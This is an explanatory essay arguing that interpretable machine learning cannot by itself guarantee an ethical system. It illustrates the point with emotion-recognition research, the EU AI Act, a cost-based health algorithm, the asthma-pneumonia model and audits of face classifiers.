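# Why interpretable machine learning does not by itself make a system ethical

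## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

Machine learning builds a model by fitting it to examples, such as past loan files marked with who repaid, or photographs of faces labelled with emotions. The finished model turns new inputs into outputs, but when the model is complex, even the engineers who built it can't easily follow how. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers in explainable AI try to increase it to find errors, satisfy regulators and learn about the data, and very often because they expect a system that people can understand to be fairer and more ethical.

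In *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023) reviewed the use of interpretability in systems that read emotions from faces and voices, and recommended more and better use of it. In a short ethical impact statement at the end, they cautioned that implementing interpretable methods, even rigorously, "does not guarantee ethical systems". They gave one reason, citing a study of data scientists, which was that explanations can lead people to trust a model's output too much, and a developer could deliberately exploit that effect. They asked researchers to consider the entire pipeline, from data collection to deployment, in an interdisciplinary setting.

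The statement is only one paragraph long. Over-trust is only one way an interpretable system can go wrong, and a critic could hope to fix it with better explanations. The more general claim, that no explanation, however good, could guarantee that a system is ethical, needs a separate argument.

### The review behind the statement

Johnson and colleagues searched three databases in November 2022 and found 273 articles after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 65 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 29 by reading the full texts, all from 2018 to 2022. They kept only papers that listed interpretability among their contributions, so the 29 come from researchers who cared about it. Only four papers tested explanations on users. One checked the validity of its method with a quantitative analysis that didn't involve users. Most of the rest showed a few sample explanations, typically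 heat maps of which parts of a face counted most, and discussed them briefly. Few mentioned who the explanations were for.

A larger follow-up, *Explainable AI for Audio and Visual Affective Computing* (Johnson, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2024), went through 1,190 articles, kept 65, and again found only a limited set of methods. Both reviews came from the research project TRR 318. In an interview for the project's page *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, David Johnson added that evaluation is still lacking, so designers have no clear information on which explanations work best. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) has since investigated how explanations affect users' trust and understanding.

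Most authors in this field had not shown that their explanations helped anybody understand anything. The claim in this report is that even if researchers did this work properly, it would not be enough to make a system ethical.

### Kinds of method and stages of the pipeline

A model is interpretable by design when it is simple enough for a person to read directly, like a small decision tree or a linear model with a handful of weights. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces, after training, for an opaque model's output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance to the output.

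Of the 29 papers, 14 fell under the first heading and 15 under the second. The first count is generous, because only three of the 14 used strictly transparent models. Five used attention mechanisms, parts of a neural network that weight some inputs above others, and researchers disagree about how far those weights show why the network made a decision.

Methods of either kind can give global or local explanations. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, such as which facial movements push it towards "angry" across everyone. A local explanation covers a single output, such as which regions of one candidate's face produced one score. Explanations also vary in faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the model actually computes. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is bad, in which case it accurately describes the model's mistakes.

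The pipeline runs from choosing a purpose, through collecting and labelling data, modelling and deployment, to use and monitoring. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a similar sequence, in which a practitioner picks a problem, gathers data, fits a model and analyses it for answers, then goes back and changes something if the answers fall short. Interpretation happens largely in the modelling stage and the analysis after it. The practitioner chooses a method in light of the problem, the data and the audience.

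On their account, if the data do not match the population of interest, the mismatch passes into the model and limits what anyone can conclude about the original problem. Even an interpretation perfectly faithful to the model does not correct it. The cycle ends when the practitioner has a sufficient answer. That suits a scientist who wants to know how brain cells respond to images, but when the model helps to decide who gets a job, much of what matters ethically happens afterwards.

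### What "ethical" asks for

There is no agreed list of ethical requirements, but six recur often enough to use here. A system should serve a legitimate purpose, not discriminate, and be accurate enough for what depends on its outputs. It should respect the privacy of the people whose data it uses. The people it affects should be able to contest a decision, and someone should be accountable for the harm it does.

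These six demands do not include transparency because it is a means of meeting them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle, but the guidelines mostly present it as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also treats transparency as a support for the core principles rather than one of them, partly because visibility does not guarantee understanding and partly because openness can work against security. If transparency were counted as a seventh demand, a system that met it would still have to meet the other six.

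### The argument

1. At its best, interpretability gives complete and correct knowledge of a model: what it computes for any input, and how.
2. A system is more than its model. It also has a purpose, a history of data collection, people who act on the outputs, and some remedy (or none) for those it harms.
3. Two systems can contain the same model and differ in one of these other respects, so that one is ethical and the other is not.
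4. Whatever interpretability can reveal about the model is the same in both systems. It cannot tell them apart, and so knowledge of the model cannot settle whether a system is ethical.

Let M be the model, C everything else about the system, and E(M, C) the ethical verdict. If some model M has two possible surroundings C₁ and C₂ such that E(M, C₁) ≠ E(M, C₂), then E is not a function of M alone, and even complete knowledge of M does not determine the verdict.

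The argument depends most on step 3, and European law provides an example close to Johnson and colleagues' subject. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits from February 2025. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the ban exempts medical and safety uses, and emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, so it is lawful under conditions. Those conditions will apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The same emotion-recognition model, with identical weights, can therefore be illegal when a manager uses it to monitor employees' moods but lawful in a clinic.

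The Future of Privacy Forum gives the main reason for the ban as the imbalance of power between employer and worker, or school and student. No explanation of the model's outputs would show that imbalance. *Recital 44* of the Act also cites the limited reliability of emotion-recognition systems and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations. A close enough look at the model might expose those weaknesses, but they would also be present in the clinic, so they cannot explain why the ban does not apply there. Law and ethics can differ, but it is hard to see why a power imbalance that matters to legislators should not matter to someone judging the ethics.

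The same is true of the other respects in which systems differ. One recruiter may treat a score as one clue among many, while another follows it even when it is wrong, which is over-reliance. Two agencies may use the same software when only one of them lets people appeal. Data are the hardest case for the argument because they shape the model, and some of their faults show up in it. But inspecting the model does not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. If two firms trained on identical recordings and only one asked the speakers' permission, their models could still be numerically identical.

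Knowledge of the model is sometimes enough to condemn a system, though not to clear it. A model whose outputs are noise, for example, is unfit for any serious decision. But evidence that looks damning may not be. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that predict success at college from standardised tests. Applicants with money can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may be the fairer one. An auditor who finds race or sex among such a model's inputs has good reason to ask whether it is unfair, but the answer depends on facts about schools and incomes.

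Step 1 grants interpretability more than it can deliver. Suzuki (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that an AI cannot, all at once, operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. In most applications people will not give up the complex environment, the performance or the interpretability, so the explanation cannot be completely faithful. This is a further problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but the argument above does not depend on it. The argument would hold even if every explanation were perfect, so progress in explanation methods will not overturn it.

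### What the argument leaves open

The claim is only that interpretability is not sufficient, meaning that it is not enough by itself to make a system ethical. Whether it is necessary, meaning that a system cannot be ethical without it, is a separate question. Deck and colleagues point out that comparing a model's results across groups can show whether it meets a statistical standard of fairness, without any explanation method. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, draw on Wittgenstein to argue that a tool itself needs no justification so long as its use has one. These are reasons to doubt that every ethical demand requires interpretability, but they do not show that none does. Contestability, for example, seems hard to achieve without some account of the decision.

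Knowing about a fault is also different from repairing it. Deck and colleagues borrow two terms for this distinction. An explanation serves an epistemic goal when it helps people observe whether a model is fair, and a substantial goal when someone uses it to change the model. Detecting unfairness and tracing its sources are epistemic goals, while mitigating it is a substantial goal. A lender might learn from an excellent explanation that postcode is acting as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity, which the model never receives, and then keep the model because it makes money.

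Knowledge can still create pressure to behave ethically. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes two routes from public transparency to ethical behaviour, one direct and one through accountability. The second route needs somebody with the standing to demand answers and an institution that has to give them, neither of which is a property of a model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which studies whether explanations treat people equally, similarly concludes that auditing explanations afterwards cannot substitute for enforcing fairness during training and design.

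### Would a broader definition help?

A defender of interpretability could answer that this argument depends on a narrow use of the word "interpretable". If the word means that people can understand a system's purpose, data, users and procedures as well as its model, then the two systems in step 3 no longer look alike.

A person who knew both M and C in full, and who had settled views on what ethics requires, could tell the good system from the bad one. But this definition of interpretability is very wide. Murdoch and colleagues set aside interpretability "taken to its full generality", which covers everything from designing an experiment to visualising the results, because it is then not substantially different from data science and applied statistics. A definition that also includes purposes and appeal procedures would cover parts of law and management too. The claim that interpretability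 suffices would then mean that knowing everything relevant suffices, and what are usually called interpretability methods would supply only a small part of that knowledge. Mattioli and colleagues name several aspects of fairness that explanation methods cannot address at all, among them problem framing, data sourcing, differences of power and the assignment of responsibility.

Knowledge on that scale may also be out of reach. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that the ideal of transparency assumes that seeing a system means knowing it, and that the system will stay stable enough to observe. It also cites evidence that too much information makes users worse at detecting errors.

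The more serious problem with the wider definition is that it only helps people judge a system. People who fully understand an unjust system can see that it is unjust, but the system stays as it was until somebody with the power to change it does so. "Guarantee" is a claim about how the system will be, and understanding a system can't guarantee that, however broadly interpretability is defined. If the proposal is simply that people should examine purposes, data and use as well as models, then it agrees with Johnson and colleagues and differs only in vocabulary.

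### Who holds the opposite view

Arguing against the guarantee is worthwhile only if some people believe in it. Deck and colleagues reviewed what researchers claim about explanation and fairness. From 1,003 records gathered by September 2022, they selected 122 articles published since 2016, then followed references and citations to find more, for a total of 175. They sorted the claims in these articles into seven types and raised objections to each.

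| What explanation is supposed to do | An objection from Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness, of no stated kind | Notions of fairness conflict, and a transparent model can still be unfair |
| Let people report on a model's statistical fairness | A low score for a sensitive feature does not show equal outcomes, since other features can carry the same information |
| Let people find the sources of unfairness | The finding depends on a definition of fairness that authors often leave unexamined |
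| Let people reduce unfairness | Erasing differences between groups can favour the patterns of the majority |
| Inform people's judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, with or without intent |
| Make people regard a system as fairer | People may then fail to notice unfair treatment |
| Let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system | Evidence of practical benefit is limited, and human oversight can become a formality |

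The guarantee belongs to the first type, within which Deck and colleagues distinguish three tendencies. Some authors treat explanation as necessary for fairness; one example Deck and colleagues give calls understanding a system's logic a precondition for ensuring that it is safe and fair. Others treat explanation as sufficient. The example is a 2020 overview of the field by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and co-authors, which describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". Johnson and colleagues refer their readers to this overview for a fuller introduction. Many other authors say only that explanation may help.

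Some people do hold this belief, though the survey does not suggest that most researchers would defend a guarantee if pressed. The survey also covers only fairness, one of the six demands, and its literature search ended in 2022. The belief may matter more as an assumption people habitually make when justifying a system than as a claim they state. Mattioli and colleagues observe that people often defend the use of an AI system by calling it trustworthy because it is explainable. Like the explicit claim, that defence depends on a guarantee that explainability does not provide.

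## Choosing the purpose and what to predict

A model predicts one recorded quantity, called its target. Organisations usually begin with a broader aim, such as giving extra care to the patients who would gain most from it, and developers must then find a quantity in the available data to stand in for that aim. They choose this target before they train the model, so an explanation of how the finished model makes its predictions does not assess whether the target was a good choice.

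Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick out candidates. To find the patients who would benefit most, a developer would have to estimate how each one would fare with and without the programme. That is difficult, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Nobody records need as a single number, but insurance claims record the cost of care, so developers commonly train a model to predict a patient's future costs as a substitute for need.

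The aim has shifted from benefit to need, then to cost, and then to predicted cost. An explanation of the model covers only the last step. It can show in full how a patient's claims led to a predicted cost of, say, $9,000, but not whether patients who cost more need more care.

### A rule anyone can read

Suppose a clinic has no complex model at all and follows one rule: admit a patient if last year's care cost at least 4,000. Patients in group A receive care worth 1,000 for each chronic condition they have. Patients in group B get less care for the same illnesses, worth 700 per condition. The number of conditions n that a patient needs in order to qualify is then:

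- Group A: n ≥ 4,000 / 1,000 = 4
- Group B: n ≥ 4,000 / 700 ≈ 5.7, so 6 in practice

The clinic admits a group A patient with four conditions and turns away a group B patient with five, whose care cost 3,500. If the group B patient asks why, the clinic can answer that the cost was 500 below the threshold. That answer is true and complete, and it does not mention group membership.

The clinic could instead admit everyone with at least four conditions. This rule is as easy to read as the old one, so readability is no reason to prefer it. The clinic could also keep cost as its measure and lower the threshold for group B to 2,800, which also admits people at four conditions. Because this version names the group, someone who judged rules only by their inputs would probably find it the most suspicious of the three.

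The clinic needs the figure of 700 to see what is wrong, but the rule does not contain it. Someone has to compare spending with illness in the two groups.

### The same gap in a real programme

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for a widely used commercial algorithm. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk score for its care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records, so they could check the scores against illness as well as cost.

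At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm, which did not use race as an input, did what its developers had trained it to do. At any given score, the two groups went on to have roughly equal costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

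The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

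The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
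| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation that measured the size of the disparity rather than the effect of retraining on a new target. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

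Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the rates it actually used, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each percentile.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. Obermeyer and colleagues report that this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

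An explanation of the original model might not have exposed the problem. It might have listed past costs and diagnoses as important, which are sensible inputs for predicting cost, and it could not have listed race. An alert doctor might have wondered why spending counted for so much, but would have needed health records from both groups to confirm the suspicion. The researchers did benefit from knowing the algorithm's target, and they note that outsiders without such access can document disparities but struggle to work out why they arise. But a developer can disclose a target in one line of documentation, without any explanation method.

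### Construct validity

Social scientists have studied this kind of problem for much longer than computer scientists. They use the word "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or risk. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposed using construct validity to find the sources of unfairness in computational systems.

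They distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when people repeat it. One of their examples of an unreliable measure is a model of teacher effectiveness that gave a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The cost of a patient's care may be accurate to the dollar, and so very reliable, but still be a poor measure of need.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and cost does well on some of them. It has face validity because it looks plausible: sicker people receive more care on average. It does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing else, because cost also reflects access to care. Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure accidentally captures some other construct. Only about 18% of the patients whom the health algorithm selected were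 Black, a lower share than one would expect given the greater burden of illness among Black Americans. Predictive validity concerns whether a measure correlates with the other things that the construct should correlate with, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

A standard way to test a measure is to compare it with other measures of the same construct. This test, called convergent validity, can give false reassurance if the other measures are flawed. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about scores for criminal defendants. COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests.

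*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more skeptical of these tests, arguing that a conventional check of construct or predictive validity would have passed the health algorithm because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. The disagreement seems to be mostly about which construct the evaluator starts from. Cost is a bad measure of how much care people need, so an evaluator who sets out to measure need will reject a target that an evaluator who sets out to measure use will approve.

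The tests therefore depend on a prior judgement about what the system is for. Sometimes that judgement is as much about values as facts, as when Amsterdam chose to have a model predict the "investigation-worthiness" of welfare applications. Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree, which people have to argue for.

Researchers have since applied the idea. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for health care, covers the choice of target in its first stage, model definition and design, where reviewers consider whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of language models as judges.

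### Whether faces show emotions

In the health case, the hospital's records already contained a better target. Emotion recognition is harder because there is no accepted measure of what a person feels that developers could predict instead. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) found no bodily or brain measure that consistently identifies one category of emotion and distinguishes it from the others. Researchers mostly rely on people's own reports or on observers' inferences.

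Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. The two of their criteria most relevant here are reliability, meaning that people usually make the expression when they feel the emotion, and specificity, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise.

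The evidence cited on reliability comes largely from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the predicted facial movements and measures of the emotion averaged 0.31. In studies that counted how often the expected face appeared during an emotional episode, the average was 22%, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. These rates are mostly better than chance, but the expected face usually did not appear. Studies outside the laboratory gave similar results. In one study, only 25 of 119 winning judo fighters produced the kind of smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness.

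There is much less to report on specificity, because most studies did not record how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. That rate strongly affects how useful a face is for inferring emotion. Suppose that candidates are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments from job interviews, and that they scowl in 22% of those angry moments. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900, there are 22 angry scowls and 45 others, so only about a third of scowls indicate anger. If they scowl in just 1% of the other moments, the proportion rises to 71%.

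Barrett and colleagues claim that the meaning of a facial movement varies with the person, the culture and the situation, not that faces are uninformative. They conclude that technology companies have built systems that detect facial movements rather than emotional expressions. When they wrote, software already detected these movements fairly well. It agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time in ideal laboratory conditions, although accuracy fell below 83% on everyday images in a 2017 competition. Better software can make detection on everyday images as accurate as in the laboratory without making it any more reliable to infer emotion from movement.

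Defenders of a link between emotions and faces have replied in two main ways. One is to interpret the numbers differently. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated their earlier meta-analysis, found an average effect of only 0.13 for full expressions, and concluded that there was no meaningful association. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, point out that the association in the same analyses is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

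Both sides can be right about this because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.31 corresponds to about 10% of the variance. In social psychology that may be a large effect and good evidence that emotions influence faces, but it is too weak for a recruiter to judge a single candidate by, because about 90% of the variance remains unexplained.

The other reply is that the six categories were too crude. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal as the review by Barrett and colleagues, proposes a richer taxonomy. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Keltner, Brooks and Cowen argue from large studies that there are more than 20 kinds of emotion, which often blend without sharp boundaries. The paper appears on the website of Hume AI, a company that sells audio analysis, so commercial interests are involved. Barrett and colleagues had already objected that the evidence for additional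 expressions has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the original six. But even if Keltner and colleagues are correct, their account counts against software that assigns each face one emotion from a short list.

Later studies have not settled the matter, though several support the critics:

- *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers' judgements also changed when they knew the scenario.
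- *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence, across two studies in northern Tanzania, that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces.
- Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the conclusions as still debated and argue that researchers should study the whole body in motion.

Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that the developers of several automatic tools took the link between feelings and faces for granted. Given the state of the evidence, it seems fair to expect anyone selling such a tool to show that it is valid for the people and situation in question.

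### What a heat map can tell a job applicant

Suppose an applicant's video interview receives a high score for anger. She asks why, and the company sends her a heat map showing that her brow affected the score most.

If the map is faithful, it is useful to her because it shows that the score came from her face and not from the bookcase behind her or the frame of her glasses, either of which would have been good grounds for a complaint. She may also remember squinting at the screen and guess what went wrong.

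She still does not know whether a lowered brow is a sign of anger in someone like her. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" when they heard a story that fitted those descriptions, and an applicant working through a hard question could easily be both. To find out, she would need a study of real interviews, with candidates from backgrounds like hers, that compared the scores with an independent measure of how the candidates felt. Even if the score were correct, the company would still have to show that anger in an interview is related to how well a person does the job.

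The map could make a bad score more persuasive. Many people believe that a scowl means anger, so a highlighted brow looks like confirmation. One paper that Johnson and colleagues reviewed compared the facial movements that counted most in a linear model with the judgements of human experts. Agreement shows that the model and the experts rely on the same cues, but the experts could be wrong about what those cues mean. Johnson and colleagues correctly note that named facial movements are easier to understand as inputs than abstract features. An explanation that uses them can show the applicant exactly which movements raised her score, but the inference from those movements to her feelings is still weak.

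### The EU ban

In the EU, the company should not be scoring her emotions at all. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work to include recruitment. The ban has exemptions for medical and safety uses, but not for systems that are transparent or come with good explanations, so the company could not make its system lawful by improving the heat map.

Outside work and education, the rules in December 2026 are looser. The ban does not cover a shop that reads its customers' emotions, for example, and the requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

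The Act also distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it, much as Barrett and colleagues do. Software that registers an obvious smile or frown does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer what the person feels. Two companies could therefore run the same detector on the same interviews, with the same explanation for every output, and only the one that treats a frown as anger would break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to a model that predicts interview performance directly from face, voice and words, as one of the systems in Johnson and colleagues' review does. Its target is not an emotion, so a regulator would have to decide whether it infers emotions along the way. An explanation of the model could help with that decision, but the regulator would still need to know what the employer wanted the score for.

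## Collecting and labelling the data

Once developers have chosen a target, they need training examples. Each example pairs inputs with a label, the recorded value of the target. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle*, distinguish two ways such data can be flawed. The data may misrepresent the world, for instance because some labels are wrong or a group is almost absent. Or they may represent the world accurately, including patterns nobody should want a model to reproduce. The best-known success of interpretability involved data of this second kind.

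### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, this was because a less accurate system with readable rules had learned a strange one: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

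Asthmatic patients really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home, 6% die in intensive care, and 11% of all other patients die. If nearly every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate is about 6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others, and any model that fits the records well will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home could raise the death rate among asthmatic patients from 6% towards 25%.

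Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team noticed the rule and raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting. Caruana thinks that nobody needs a medical background to question such a rule, which seems right because most people know that asthma is bad for the lungs. But the team needed the doctors to explain it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so they knew that these patients got aggressive treatment. They added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. The model contained none of this information, and in the version of the data that Caruana and colleagues later studied, none of the 46 inputs recorded patients' treatment.

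The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also picked up the asthma pattern, because they had learned from the same data. The researchers knew ways to repair that, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, because they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

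Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data from 14,199 of the patients using an additive model, which uses a separate graph to convert each input into a risk score and then adds the scores. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, possibly for the same reason.

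The graphs also revealed missing data. The heart rate graph had an odd shape, which led the researchers to find that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

This is strong evidence for interpretability, partly because an outcome audit could easily have missed the problem. Such an audit compares a system's results across groups without looking inside the model. The predictions for asthmatic patients matched the recorded deaths, so their error rates would have looked fine.

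The graphs were less helpful for deciding what to do next. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or asking an expert to redraw it so that asthma raises risk. But it is hard to estimate the size of that increase from the data if few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment. The researchers also could not tell which other oddities were genuine. For example, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, and they could only guess why, suggesting retirement as a reason for the first jump.

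Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on the user. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs should leave it unchanged, because asthmatic patients will presumably continue to get good care. But the term is dangerous for a hospital choosing whom to send home.

### Signals that nobody suspects

The asthma rule was easy to question because it used a medical condition that people already understood. Many models take in pixels instead, and can pick up a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had produced the X-ray.

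In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert someone who did not already suspect a spurious signal. They planted the signals themselves so that they knew the right answer. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image from the pre-puberty class and trained a model on the images. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the work on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

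To check that a model really used a signal s linked to class j, they added s to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how often its prediction f switched to j:

P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

They counted a model as defective if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared heat maps with two other types of post-hoc explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has defined. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an output.

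When the researchers knew the signal and looked for it, the heat maps and the concept method could pick out the tag and the stripes, though they did poorly with the blur. An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it, and on those X-rays none of the three types conclusively exposed the fault. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it.

The measurements can be read somewhat more favourably. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave the defective and normal models maps with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale. The maps did differ, but an engineer usually has only one model, with no defect-free version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to score every type of explainer on the same task, with the signal still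 unknown, and concluded more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each participant saw a dog-breed classifier with one type of explanation or none, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

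| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw no explanation recommended the defective model as readily as the normal one. Heat maps and concept scores moved recommendations to the middle of the scale, which is not decisive enough for a deployment decision. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. The concept method also depends on someone naming the right concept to test. The experiments covered only image models, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of data.

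### Who is in the sample

A heat map shows what a model does with one image, so it cannot show who is missing from the thousands of images used to train the model. If a service mistakes a woman for a man and the map highlights her jaw, she cannot tell from the map whether the developers trained the model on many women who look like her or on almost none.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found a gap of this sort without examining the inner workings of any model. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by apparent gender and skin type. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial services that classified faces as male or female.

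| Service | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would not have guessed the figures in the first. Standard test sets would also have hidden the gap, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one that Buolamwini and Gebru examined and 86.2% of another. They also considered whether poor photographs caused the gap, but the pattern was much the same in the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces.

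The audit could not establish the cause because none of the companies described its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that the data contained too few examples of the facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that may go with darker skin. An audit can also miss problems, as Adebayo and colleagues found with explanations. The auditor has to decide which groups to compare, and one who compared only women with men would have seen a gap of 8 to 21 percentage points but missed how heavily the errors fell on darker-skinned women.

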